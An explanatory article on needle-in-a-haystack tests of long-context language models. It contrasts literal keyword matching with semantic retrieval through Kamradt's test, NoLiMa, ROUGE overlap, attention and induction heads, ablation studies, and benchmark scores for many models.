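# Literal token matching versus semantic retrieval in needle-in-a-haystack tests

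## Needle tests, word overlap and the attention heads that look things up

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the longest sequence it can handle at once. Windows have grown from a few thousand tokens to a million or more, enough for several books. A long window is of little use if the model cannot find information in it, and the usual quick check is the needle-in-a-haystack test. A tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text, the haystack, and asks the model a question whose answer appears only in the needle.

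Models find the needle far more often when the question repeats words from it than when they must infer the connection from meaning or background knowledge. Researchers have studied why in two ways. Some rewrite the needle or the question and measure the change in accuracy. Others identify the attention heads that find the needle (an attention head is a small component that moves information from one token's position to another) and switch them off to see what the model can no longer do.

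### The sandwich in Dolores Park

Most later versions of the test are based on Kamradt's *Needle In A Haystack* (2023), a short public program. Its best-known needle is "The best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich and sit ...". The question is "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?", and the haystack consists of essays by the investor Paul Graham.

The program varies the length of the haystack in tokens and the depth of the needle, which runs from 0% at the start of the text to 100% at the end. Each combination fills one cell of a heatmap, which shows where a model starts to miss the needle. Kamradt ran the program on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 8 November 2023 and on Anthropic's Claude 2.1 two weeks later.

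A second language model grades each reply against the correct answer. Kamradt's scale has five grades (1, 3, 5, 7 and 10), running from an unrelated answer to a perfect one, but graders rarely use the middle grades. Inspect Evals, a library under the UK government's GitHub account, has a version of the test called *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*. It includes results for two Mistral models, and nearly all the grades were 10 or 1. Some of the low grades were mistakes by the grader. One needle concerned a "Virtual Rocket Band" that played on the Moon, and the grader marked a correct answer down because no band has ever performed there.

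A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to find the needle. Machlab and Battle (2024), in *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent*, tested nine models on three different needles in the same essays. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on a sentence about a fictitious startup's patent and 68.2% on the sandwich needle. When they replaced San Francisco and Dolores Park with invented places, it scored 93.7%. When it failed on the original needle, GPT-4 Turbo recommended places such as the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz, answering from its training. The sandwich test therefore partly measures whether a model answers from the supplied text rather than from its training. Length still mattered, since the failures were concentrated beyond 32,000 tokens. One small model, Llama 2 13B, did slightly better with the real places than with the invented ones.

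Scores on the plain needle test soon bunched near the top. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models that all claimed context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and nearly all were close to perfect on it. On a set of 13 tasks, most of them harder, only about half kept a satisfactory average at 32,000 tokens. The paper set a low bar for "satisfactory", which was the average that the small Llama 2 7B model gets at 4,000 tokens.

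A test on which everyone scores 100% also can't measure progress within a single model. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B through 200 billion tokens of extra training meant to double its window to 64,000 tokens. Its score on the sandwich needle was near the ceiling after 20 billion tokens and stayed at 100% from 50 billion on. Its perplexity, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct words, kept improving until about 150 billion. Perplexity was also a somewhat better guide to results on other long-text benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.82 in absolute value, against 0.75 for the ordinary score.

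The plain test is easy partly because the needle stands out from the surrounding text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) makes this point about a popular variant whose needle assigns a "special magic number" to some word. The sentence is so unlike the rest of the haystack that a model gets a strong signal to retain it, and even architectures with weaker recall look nearly flawless on this variant. The words that the needle shares with the question are a second cue, and a tester can remove this overlap without making the needle any less odd.

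### Two kinds of overlap

The needle contains nine of the ten words in the San Francisco question, all but "What". This question–needle overlap helps a model *find* the needle. The needle also contains the answer, a sandwich and a park, word for word. This needle–answer overlap lets the model *copy* the answer once it has found the right place.

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) separates semantic retrieval from literal matching by using questions that avoid the needle's keywords. One needle reads "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House," and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The needle contains the answer, Yuki, but the model has to know already that the opera house is in Dresden to connect the needle to the question.

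The reverse case is just as easy to build with the same needle. If the question is which city Yuki lives in, the name is enough to find the sentence, but the sentence doesn't contain the answer, "Dresden".

ROUGE, a family of word-overlap scores from research on automatic summaries, puts numbers on this. ROUGE-1 precision, as Modarressi and colleagues use it, is the share of the question's words that also occur in the relevant text. For the sandwich it comes to

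$$\frac{9\ \text{shared words}}{10\ \text{words in the question}} = 0.9$$

which is close to the 0.905 that Modarressi and colleagues report for the plain needle test. The direction of the division matters. Dividing by the 21 words of the needle instead would give 0.43, and the score would then punish long needles for being long. The Dresden question scores 1/6, or about 0.17, because both sentences happen to contain "to". Across the whole of NoLiMa the average is 0.069, and what remains is largely this sort of debris.

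ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The San Francisco question and its needle share the eight words "the best thing to do in San Francisco", which gives a ROUGE-L precision of 0.8. The "is" no longer counts because it comes before those words in the question and after them in the needle. Researchers also use ROUGE-L to compare a model's reply with the correct answer, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

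BM25 is a ranking formula used in search engines. It gives a passage points for each query word the passage contains. Rare words earn more points, each repeat of a word adds less, and long passages are penalized. BM25 uses no information about meaning, so it is a useful baseline for word matching alone. A sentence-by-sentence BM25 search through Graham's essays would almost certainly rank the sandwich sentence first. The Dresden question shares only the word "to" with the correct sentence, so any sentence containing "has been to" would rank higher.

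The literature often uses "literal" for both kinds of overlap. Modarressi and colleagues mean the words shared by the question and the needle. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) start with the same meaning in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, but then define a literal test as one where the answer token appears in the needle, and say that in NoLiMa the answer may share no words with the needle. That description doesn't fit NoLiMa, because every question asks for a character's name and the needle contains that name.

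If the needle contains "Yuki", a component that only copies could perform the last step of the task after something else has found the sentence. So if a model fails on NoLiMa when its copying components are disabled, the failure doesn't show that those components found the sentence. If the model still succeeds, some other part of it can produce the word that copying would also have supplied. In either case, the experimenter has to say whether the result concerns finding the sentence or producing the answer.

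The term "multi-hop" causes similar confusion. Going from the Semper Opera House to Dresden takes one associative hop, meaning one piece of background knowledge that links the needle to the question. NoLiMa also asks which character has been to the state of Saxony, which takes two hops, from opera house to city and from city to state. Some hops rest on common sense rather than geography. For example, a needle about a character who has been vegan for years answers a question about who cannot eat fish-based meals. In all these cases the haystack contains only one relevant sentence, so the links can only come from the model's weights.

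In chained-evidence tasks, every link is in the text. In the variable-tracking task of Hsieh and colleagues, one line sets X1 to 12345, another sets X2 equal to X1, and a third sets X3 equal to X2, all at scattered positions. The model must list every variable that holds the value 12345. The task requires every line but no world knowledge. Each step is a word match, since "12345" leads to X1 and each variable's name leads to the next line. A task with many hops can therefore be literal at every hop, even though a question with a single associative hop offers no useful word match.

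### What an attention head does

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a long vector of numbers for each token. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its results back into them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Attention heads carry information between positions, while the other layers work on each position separately.

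A head starts by multiplying the vector $x$ at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q = W_Q x$, a key $k = W_K x$ and a value $v = W_V x$. To update position $i$, it compares the query there with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The comparison is a dot product, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. (Real models also rescale these scores and build in information about position.) The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

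$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

Finally, the head multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, multiplies that sum by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the vector at position $i$.

Since the attention weights add up to one, adding tokens to the context leaves less weight for each of the others. Suppose one needle token scores 12 and every other token scores 0. The needle token gets 99% of the weight among 1,000 tokens and still gets 84% among 32,000. If the match is weaker and scores only 5, the needle token gets 13% among 1,000 tokens and less than half a percent among 32,000. The longer context therefore removes a much larger proportion of the weight from a weak match than from a strong one. Real scores are messier, and many heads work at once, but the arithmetic gives a reason to expect that if a paraphrase produces a weaker match than a repeated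 word does, it will fail first as texts get longer.

Elhage and colleagues split each attention head into two parts that can be studied separately. The QK circuit, made from the query and key matrices, determines where the head reads. The OV circuit, made from the value and output matrices, determines what the head writes based on what it reads, so two heads can read the same token and write quite different things.

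The vector a head reads at a token also holds information about more than that token. By the middle of the network, the vector at "House" contains information from earlier tokens, possibly including that the sentence is about Yuki. A head could therefore attend to "House" and write something that favours "Yuki", and the attention weights alone would not show this.

At the end of the network, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can estimate how much one head directly pushed the model toward "Yuki" by taking the dot product of that head's output and the unembedding vector for "Yuki". This estimate excludes any effect the head's output has through later layers.

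### Induction heads

The induction head is the best-understood lookup mechanism in a transformer. Given a text of the form [A][B] ... [A], it predicts [B], the token that followed [A] last time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a text that contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later reaches "The cat" again, where the likely next word is "sat".

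The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer attends to the previous token and copies information about it forward, so the vector at "sat" also carries some information about "cat". The induction head is in a later layer. At the second "cat", its query encodes "cat". The key at each position encodes the previous token, so the best match is the position of "sat". The head attends there, and its OV circuit copies the information at that position, which raises the score of "sat".

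This mechanism works whatever tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues gave a small model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and its induction heads still attended to the right positions, although the statistics of English could not have helped them. When an induction head finds no earlier copy of the current token, it attends to the first token of the text and has almost no effect.

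A model that answers the San Francisco question will often start by restating it, with "The best thing to do in San Francisco is". Those words are already in the haystack, followed by "eat". An induction head can copy "eat" and then continue through the sentence, because each copied word provides the match for the next. The word "Dresden" in the other question does not occur in its needle, so the head has no earlier [A] to match and cannot find the sentence about the opera house.

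Copying is also common. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, 10 of the 12 heads were significantly engaged in copying. Ordinary text constantly repeats names and phrases, so training rewards copying.

But induction heads may not be limited to exact matches. Olsson and colleagues define them by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, then argue that the same heads in larger models also do "fuzzy" matching, in which an earlier token A* need only be similar to the current token A. If "Semper Opera House" and "Dresden" are close enough in the space where a head compares queries and keys, a fuzzy head could match them. The evidence is causal for small models but, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, mostly correlational for large models, which are the ones people give needle tests to.

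### Switching heads off

Researchers use ablation to test whether certain heads cause a behavior or merely correlate with it. They disable those heads, run the model again and record what it can no longer do. The simplest method is to multiply a head's output by zero. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, masked the heads that most often copied needle tokens into the reply. The model still wrote fluent English, but in one case it recommended going to the beach in San Francisco and left out the sandwich mentioned in the needle. Masking the same number of random heads as a control did much less harm, which suggests that the failure came from losing the copying heads in particular.

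Zero can be an unnatural value, however, and the layers above may fail simply because they never received such an input in training. Gema and colleagues therefore replace a head's query with its average over a sample of trials. The head still works, but which tokens it attends to no longer depends on the question.

Ablation can overstate or understate how much the removed heads contribute to retrieval. A large drop in accuracy may come from general damage to the model, so a careful experiment also tests it on tasks that require no lookup, such as arithmetic. A small drop may only mean that other heads compensated. For example, when Wu and colleagues masked only the strongest heads, the weaker ones still recovered part of the needle, and the model could mention the sandwich but leave out the park.

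## NoLiMa: a needle test without shared keywords

Modarressi and colleagues meant NoLiMa's questions to be easy once a model has the right sentence. If a model answers the question about Yuki and Dresden in a short text but fails in a long one, missing knowledge can't be the reason, because the question requires the same knowledge in both.

### Needles and questions

NoLiMa has five groups of needles. Each group gives one kind of fact about a character, such as which building they live next to or what they cannot eat. The needle and the question contain different keywords, and the model has to connect them. There are 28 such keyword pairs, including Semper Opera House and Dresden.

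The same needle can answer a one-hop or a two-hop question. In one example, a character says they are lactose intolerant. The one-hop question asks who cannot drink milk. The two-hop question asks who cannot drink a cappuccino, so answering it also requires knowing that a cappuccino contains milk.

Each group comes in two word orders. The default version of the lactose needle reads "A message came in from Yuki saying, 'I'm lactose intolerant,' and nothing more". The inverse version puts the name last, as in "A message came in saying, 'I'm lactose intolerant,' from Yuki". A transformer might behave differently on the two, because the vector at each token can only draw on the tokens up to that point. In the default version, the vector at "intolerant" can include the information that Yuki is speaking. In the inverse version, the name comes later, so an attention head that attends to "intolerant"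 can't get the name from that vector.

The 28 keyword pairs yield 58 question–needle pairs when combined with the different word orders and question types. The prompt instructs the model to give only the final answer, which it may base on stated facts or strong logical inferences.

### Building the haystack

NoLiMa's haystack consists of short snippets from books, shuffled and joined together, whereas Kamradt's was a set of essays. Because the shuffled text keeps changing subject, a sentence about an opera house probably stands out less in it than a sentence about a sandwich does among essays on startups. A model also cannot have memorized the haystack as a whole, though it may have memorized individual snippets.

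Modarressi and colleagues use two filters to remove material in ordinary books that could spoil the test. The first targets words that resemble the question's keyword. If the question mentions Dresden and a snippet contains a similar name, the model may focus on that snippet only because it is the closest match. Software compares the words in the books with the keyword, and the researchers remove the misleading ones. The second filter targets passages that accidentally answer the question. A novel may contain a character who has travelled to Saxony or who refuses meat, and the test would mark a model wrong for naming that character even though the answer is defensible. A language model searches the books for such passages, and the researchers check what it finds and remove the real conflicts.

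The benchmark has five of these shuffled haystacks, and each needle goes into each haystack at 26 evenly spaced positions. The number of tests at every context length is therefore

$$58\ \text{pairs} \times 5\ \text{haystacks} \times 26\ \text{positions} = 7{,}540$$

These tests repeat a small set of questions many times. A model that doesn't know where one landmark is can fail the same question 130 times, once for every combination of haystack and position, which lowers its score by 1.7 points. The repetition averages out the effects of position and surrounding text, but it doesn't measure how the model would do on kinds of facts other than the five tested.

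Running the full set at many lengths takes a lot of compute, so later papers often cut it down. *HeadMem* (2026), a study of how to store a text compactly for later questions, keeps all 58 pairs but places each one at five depths in a single haystack, for 290 tests per length. A reply counts as correct if it contains the character's name. With 290 tests, a model whose true accuracy is 50% will typically score about three points too high or too low by chance. With the full set's 7,540 tests, the error would be about half a point at best, since that figure assumes all the tests are independent.

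### How much overlap is left

Modarressi and colleagues compared NoLiMa with earlier tests by ROUGE-1 precision:

| Test | ROUGE-1 precision |
|---|---|
| Original needle test | 0.905 |
| RULER, single needle | 0.571 |
| NoLiMa | 0.069 |

The RULER figure understates how literal that test is, because ROUGE gives every word the same weight, and a match on a rare name counts no more than a match on "the". The question is about the special magic number for some word "mentioned in the provided text", and the needle doesn't repeat that closing phrase, which lowers the average. But the word that identifies the needle appears in both, so a model can find the needle by matching that word alone.

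The comparison also includes long-document question answering, with questions about whole books. The scores there are above 0.9, but they are inflated because the calculation compares the question with the entire document rather than with the passage that answers it. A novel contains nearly every ordinary word a question could use, so a question that shared no words with its passage would still score high. These scores therefore aren't evidence that such tests are as easy to solve by word matching as the sandwich test.

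A search system can compare meanings as well as words, so low word overlap doesn't by itself make a sentence hard to find. It compares meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested an OpenAI embedding model on NoLiMa's needles about lactose and veganism. Their longest haystack had a million characters, divided into 5,730 lines. For one-hop questions, the search had to return 96 lines to be sure of including the needle. For two-hop questions, it had to return more than 202,000 characters, about a fifth of the text. A general measure of meaning can therefore detect the connection between question and needle, but it ranks many irrelevant lines above the needle.

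### Base score and effective length

A model can fail a NoLiMa question because the text is long or because it lacks the background knowledge the question requires, such as the fact that a cappuccino contains milk. The base score is meant to separate these two causes. To compute it, Modarressi and colleagues test every question–needle pair in haystacks of 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens, average the pair's scores at each length, keep the highest of the three averages, and then average the results over all pairs. The effective length is the longest tested context at which the model keeps at least 85% of its base score.

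Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a base score of 97.3. Its threshold is

$$0.85 \times 97.3 = 82.7$$

It scores 87.4 at 2K (2,000 tokens) but falls below the threshold at 4K, where it scores 81.5. Its effective length is therefore 2K, although its context window is 128K.

The model kept 83.8% of its base score at 4K, just below the threshold. A threshold of 83% would have doubled its effective length. The tested lengths also double at each step, so a one-step difference between two models may not mean much.

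Effective length is also relative to each model's base score. A model with a base score of 60 needs only 51 to pass, so it could have a longer effective length than Llama 3.3 while giving more wrong answers at every length. RULER avoids this problem by using the same passing score for all models, but a model that lacks some of the required knowledge may then fail at every length. Under either method, the effective length is of little use without the scores used to calculate it.

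### The scores in 2025

Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models with claimed context windows of at least 128K tokens. At 32K, 11 of the 13 scored below half their base score. (An earlier abstract of the paper gives 10 of 12 models, and both counts are still cited.) GPT-4o was one of the exceptions, falling from a base score of 99.3 to 69.7 at 32K. Its effective length was 8K.

The other models' scores fell in longer texts even when their base scores were high. Llama 3.3 70B was only two points behind GPT-4o in short texts, but at 32K tokens it scored 42.7, which was 27 points behind. A conventional needle test would have shown little of this gap.

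Modarressi and colleagues suggest that attention has more trouble finding the relevant information in a long context when there are no literal matches. This agrees with the softmax arithmetic, in which extra tokens hurt weak matches most. The main scores alone can't establish this explanation, because models might also get worse at using long texts for other reasons. Ruling those out requires a comparison test that uses the same needles with the matching words put back.

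An appendix covers two later models. GPT-4.1, which has a million-token context window, reached an effective length of 16K, twice that of GPT-4o. It still scored 64.7 at 128K, not far below GPT-4o's score at 32K. The other model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was tested with its reasoning mode turned off, so that it had to answer directly.

### Models tested in 2026

All these models are now old. Papers from 2026 include NoLiMa scores for newer ones, but many of these are small, and the settings differ from paper to paper.

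*MiniCPM-SALA* (2026), a technical report by the MiniCPM Team, compares five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The team ran both RULER and NoLiMa with the evaluation software OpenCompass:

| Model | RULER 64K | RULER 128K | NoLiMa 32K | NoLiMa 64K | NoLiMa 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-SALA | 92.7 | 89.4 | 54.5 | 43.0 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 71.7 | 43.4 | 23.4 | 11.3 |
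| Nemotron-Nano-v2 | 88.8 | 68.0 | 19.7 | 11.8 | 5.8 |
| Falcon-H1R | 56.5 | 36.3 | 14.9 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| Ministral-3-R | 70.7 | 45.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Every model does far worse on NoLiMa than on RULER at the same length. Nemotron-Nano-v2 ranks second on RULER at 64K, eight points ahead of Qwen3-8B, but scores only half as high as Qwen on NoLiMa. So a high RULER average is a poor guide to how well a model will do without shared keywords.

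MiniCPM-SALA scores highest of the five models on both benchmarks. In its unusual design, a quarter of the layers attend to selected parts of the text, and the rest use a form of attention that compresses the text and takes less compute. Qwen3-8B uses ordinary attention throughout and scores at least 11 points lower on NoLiMa at every length. But the two models were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show that the design is responsible.

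The report doesn't give base scores or the prompt, or state whether the models could reason before answering. These omissions matter most for Ministral-3-R, which scored between 2 and 4 at all three lengths. That doesn't look like a decline caused by length. On the two-needle version of MRCR, another long-context test, it had the best result of the five models, with 50.3 at 128K. Perhaps the scoring program rejected the format of its answers, or perhaps it would have failed on a short text too. A base score would have shown whether length contributed to the low scores.

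*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports NoLiMa scores for two unmodified Qwen models as a baseline for its own method. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7 at 4K to 17.2 at 32K, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6 to 4.0. On one of RULER's question-answering tasks, both models lost less than 10 points over the same range and stayed above 75.

The method in that paper adjusts how the model encodes token positions based on the question. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 4K from 36.7 to 56.5. This change presumably doesn't add any geographic knowledge, so the unmodified model must have failed many questions despite having the knowledge needed to answer them.

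Comparing scores between these two papers is risky. At 32K tokens, Qwen3-8B scores 43.4 in one and Qwen3-4B scores 4.0 in the other. Model size may explain part of this gap, but the papers may also have used different modes, since Qwen3 models can either reason before answering or answer directly.

Nemotron-3-Nano, a newer model from NVIDIA, shows the same pattern in *UNREAL* (2026). Its accuracy drops sharply between 4K and 128K tokens when it is given the full text, but is much higher when a retrieval system first selects passages.

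For recent closed models, the nearest thing to a NoLiMa score comes from Banerjee and colleagues. They used NoLiMa's answer-only prompt but just two of its needle groups, the ones about lactose and veganism. Two groups in two word orders at four depths make 16 tests for each question type and length. They measured length in characters, and by their own conversions 10,000 characters are about 2,000 tokens and a million are roughly 240,000. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 16, with a dash where the text was too long for the model:

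| Model | One-hop, 10K characters | One-hop, 100K | One-hop, 1M | Two-hop, 10K | Two-hop, 100K | Two-hop, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 16 | – | 14 | 13 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
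| GPT-OSS-120B | 12 | 15 | – | 8 | 4 | – |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 12 | 9 | – | 6 | 2 | – |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered every one-hop question correctly at every length, and GPT-5 missed only one two-hop question at a million characters. This is far better than the 2025 results would suggest. But GPT-5 normally reasons before it answers, even when the prompt asks for the answer alone, so its result isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's original score.

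The two needle groups also seem easier than the full benchmark. GPT-4.1 was tested in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. At 500,000 characters (about 120,000 tokens), Banerjee and colleagues recorded 30 correct answers out of 32 (94%) across the two question types. The same model scored 64.7 on all of NoLiMa at 128K, so GPT-5's 15 or 16 correct answers are not equivalent to a NoLiMa score of 95.

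Sixteen tests is also a very small sample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 two-hop questions correctly at 500,000 characters and 11 at 600,000, and the extra text surely didn't cause the improvement. Gemini 3 Flash made more mistakes in the shortest haystack than in the longest. The steadier declines of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 on two-hop questions are more convincing because they continue over a hundredfold increase in length.

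The prompt can matter as much as the length of the haystack. When Banerjee and colleagues also asked for the line numbers that supported the answer, GPT-OSS-120B's correct two-hop answers fell from 8 to 1 in the shortest haystack. Gemini 3 Flash improved with the same prompt, from 13 to 15 at a million characters. A NoLiMa score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt, particularly for two-hop questions.

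Banerjee and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 elsewhere in their study but did not run them on these needles. No NoLiMa scores appear to have been published for the newest models, the GPT-6 series, Claude Fable and Gemini 4. The scores from 2025 are no basis for guessing how these models would do, because the effective length doubled between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released less than a year apart.

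## NoLiMa's control experiments: adding word matches back and adding false ones

Llama 3.3 70B answers nearly all of NoLiMa's questions in short texts but fewer than half at 32K tokens. The lack of shared words between question and needle is one possible cause, but a longer text also puts more distance between the two and gives the model more to read. To separate these causes, Modarressi and colleagues kept the needles the same and changed the question, the surrounding text or the needle's position. They ran most of these tests on Llama 3.3 70B.

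### Naming the opera house

A direct question repeats the needle's own keyword. Llama's accuracy at 32K depends heavily on which version of the question it gets:

| Type | Example | Accuracy at 32K |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Who lives next to the Semper Opera House? | 98.5 |
| One-hop | Who has been to Dresden? | 56.2 |
| Two-hop | Who has been to Saxony? | 25.9 |

When the question shares a keyword with the needle, Llama names the right character almost every time. So it can handle 32K tokens of shuffled book snippets and extract a name from these sentences. Any errors on the other two versions involve linking the question to the needle.

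However, the direct question both restores the shared keyword and removes the inference, since answering it no longer requires knowing where the opera house is. Llama's base score of 97.3 shows that it has this kind of knowledge, but a long text may make the knowledge harder to apply for reasons unrelated to word matching. A better control would add a word match and keep the inference.

### Four names to choose from

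NoLiMa's multiple-choice version asks the same question about Dresden or Saxony, then lists four characters, one of whom is Yuki. At 32K, Llama's one-hop score rises from 56.2 to 93.1 and its two-hop score from 25.9 to 87.2. The inference is the same, but the question now shares a word with the needle, so Llama's lower scores on the original version seem to come from the lack of a literal match.

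But in the multiple-choice version, the word shared with the needle is the answer itself, "Yuki", and the question's keyword still doesn't appear in the needle. In a direct question, the match is the opera house, which Llama can use to locate the needle but must still find out who lives there. The list also narrows the answer to four people, while the answer to the open question could be any character in the haystack.

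Random guessing is the easy part to correct for. If Llama knows the answer to a share $p$ of the questions and picks at random on the rest, its score is $p + (1-p)/4$. For the two-hop questions this gives

$$p = \frac{0.872 - 0.25}{0.75} \approx 0.83$$

and the same correction takes the one-hop score from 93 to 91. (The open two-hop score of 25.9 is close to 25 only by coincidence. Without a list, a random guess would rarely be right.)

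A short list also helps a model that has some idea of the answer, and this correction doesn't touch that. Suppose the haystack mentions 40 characters and Llama always ranks the right one third. It would score zero on the open question. Now give it a list with the right name and three others drawn at random from the remaining 39. Llama picks the right name whenever the two it ranks higher are both missing from the list, which happens with probability

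$$\frac{37 \times 36 \times 35}{39 \times 38 \times 37} \approx 0.85$$

That figure involves no word matching, yet it is close to Llama's actual score of 87.2. Real rankings would vary from question to question, but a narrower choice could in principle produce a jump of this size.

The source of the three wrong names also matters. If they don't occur in the haystack, Llama can check which of the four names does, without using the information about Dresden. Literal matching would then explain the high score, but only by letting the model skip the task.

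One control could narrow the choice to the four names without adding a word match, by keeping the names out of the prompt. The experimenter would ask the open question and compare the probabilities Llama gives to the four names, ignoring the answer it writes. If Llama guessed at random among the four names on the questions it now gets wrong, it would score about 44%, which is the 26% it already answers correctly plus a quarter of the rest. A score near 44% would mean that most of the improvement comes from including the names in the question, while a score near 87% would mean that the smaller choice explains all of it.

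The opposite control would list every character named in the haystack, which would add the match without narrowing the choice. Each wrong name should also appear in a sentence much like the needle, next to a landmark in another city, so that finding a name isn't enough to answer the question.

### One false match

Modarressi and colleagues also added a misleading match, a distractor sentence that contains the question's keyword but has no bearing on the answer. For the Dresden question, the distractor would mention Dresden without hinting at who has been there.

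With this one sentence in the haystack, GPT-4o's effective length fell from 8K to 1K. It now failed at 2K and 4K, where it had scored 98.0 and 95.7 in the ordinary test.

The distractor's effect is stronger evidence that GPT-4o relies on word matching than its low scores at 32K are. A model that never used shared words might still do badly on NoLiMa, because inference in a long text could be difficult for many reasons. But the distractor would be unlikely to mislead such a model, since it adds only a few words and leaves the needle, the question and the inference unchanged.

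The softmax arithmetic from earlier suggests why a single sentence can hurt retrieval so much. Suppose a needle token scores 8 in some attention head and every other token scores 0. Among 1,000 tokens, the needle token gets 75% of the weight. Adding one distractor token that scores 10, because it repeats the question's keyword exactly, cuts the needle token's share to 11%. The distractor takes as much weight as $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, extra tokens of ordinary text would.

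However, the word "Dresden" also matches the question perfectly in meaning, so an embedding search would probably rank the distractor above the needle too. The test therefore can't distinguish a component that compares words from one that compares meanings and treats an identical word as the closest match. A second distractor that mentions "the capital of Saxony" instead would help distinguish them. If it lowered accuracy as much as the first, the effect would not depend on the exact word.

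The result also suggests that NoLiMa's ordinary scores overstate how well models would do on real documents. NoLiMa filtered the haystack to remove words that resembled the question's keyword, but a company's files aren't filtered this way. Someone who asks about Dresden is quite likely to be searching documents that mention it repeatedly.

### A helpful sentence with the same keyword

A sentence with the question's keyword can also be useful. Banerjee and colleagues added one to the needles about veganism and lactose. In one example, the needle is still "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years," and the question is who cannot eat brandade. The added sentence explains that brandade is a fish-based dish made with salted cod. The model then has to link the two sentences, but the only background knowledge it has to supply is that vegans don't eat fish.

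The two sentences make an interesting contrast. The helper shares the word "brandade" with the question, while the needle shares no keyword with either of them. Banerjee and colleagues asked each model to cite the lines that supported its answer, and recorded how often it cited each sentence in haystacks of up to a million characters:

| Model | Cited the needle (%) | Cited the helper (%) |
|---|---|---|
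| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5 | 95.1 | 98.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 | 80.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6 | 21.4 |
| o3-mini | 54.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1 | 29.4 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 11.8 | 6.5 |

o3-mini behaves as expected of a model that depends on shared words. It usually cites the sentence with the keyword and often misses the one that contains the answer. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cite the answer sentence three times as often as the keyword sentence. They can probably connect brandade with fish without a source, so they don't cite one. The sentences a model cites can therefore differ from the ones it found.

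In a further variant, the helper contradicts common knowledge, so a model can't get the link from its training. One helper describes falafel as containing minced lamb, and another describes black coffee as brewed in milk. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered most questions correctly. GLM-5.2's accuracy fell only from 79% to 72%, but GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 28% to 8%. Many of GPT-OSS-120B's correct answers with the truthful helper may therefore have come from what it learned about the dish in training, although it may instead have read the false sentence and disregarded it.

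### Hops and word order

One-hop and two-hop questions can be about the same needle, so comparing Llama's scores on them helps show the effect of the second hop. The gap must be small in short texts, because Llama's overall base score is 97.3. At 32K, it is 30 points. The second hop therefore adds little difficulty for Llama in short texts but makes the needle much harder to find in long ones.

That fits a weak match. "Saxony" is presumably a weaker cue for an opera house in Dresden than "Dresden" is, and extra tokens take proportionally more attention from a weak cue. It would also fit another explanation, that the model needs several layers to work out the connection and has too few left for the search. The accuracy scores don't support one explanation over the other.

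Word order matters too. Modarressi and colleagues found the inverse needles, which put the character's name after the fact, harder than the default ones.

NoLiMa conjectures that causal attention is responsible, because it keeps a token's vector from containing a name that comes later. In "There was a vegan guest, named Stuart," an attention head that attends to "vegan" can't retrieve the name from that token's vector. The model has to either find the vector at "Stuart," where veganism is only part of the context, or use a second lookup to get from "vegan" to "Stuart."

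This is plausible, but Modarressi and colleagues didn't test it by examining a model's internal workings. The two versions of the vegan needle also differ in content as well as order, since one reports a remark and the other describes a guest.

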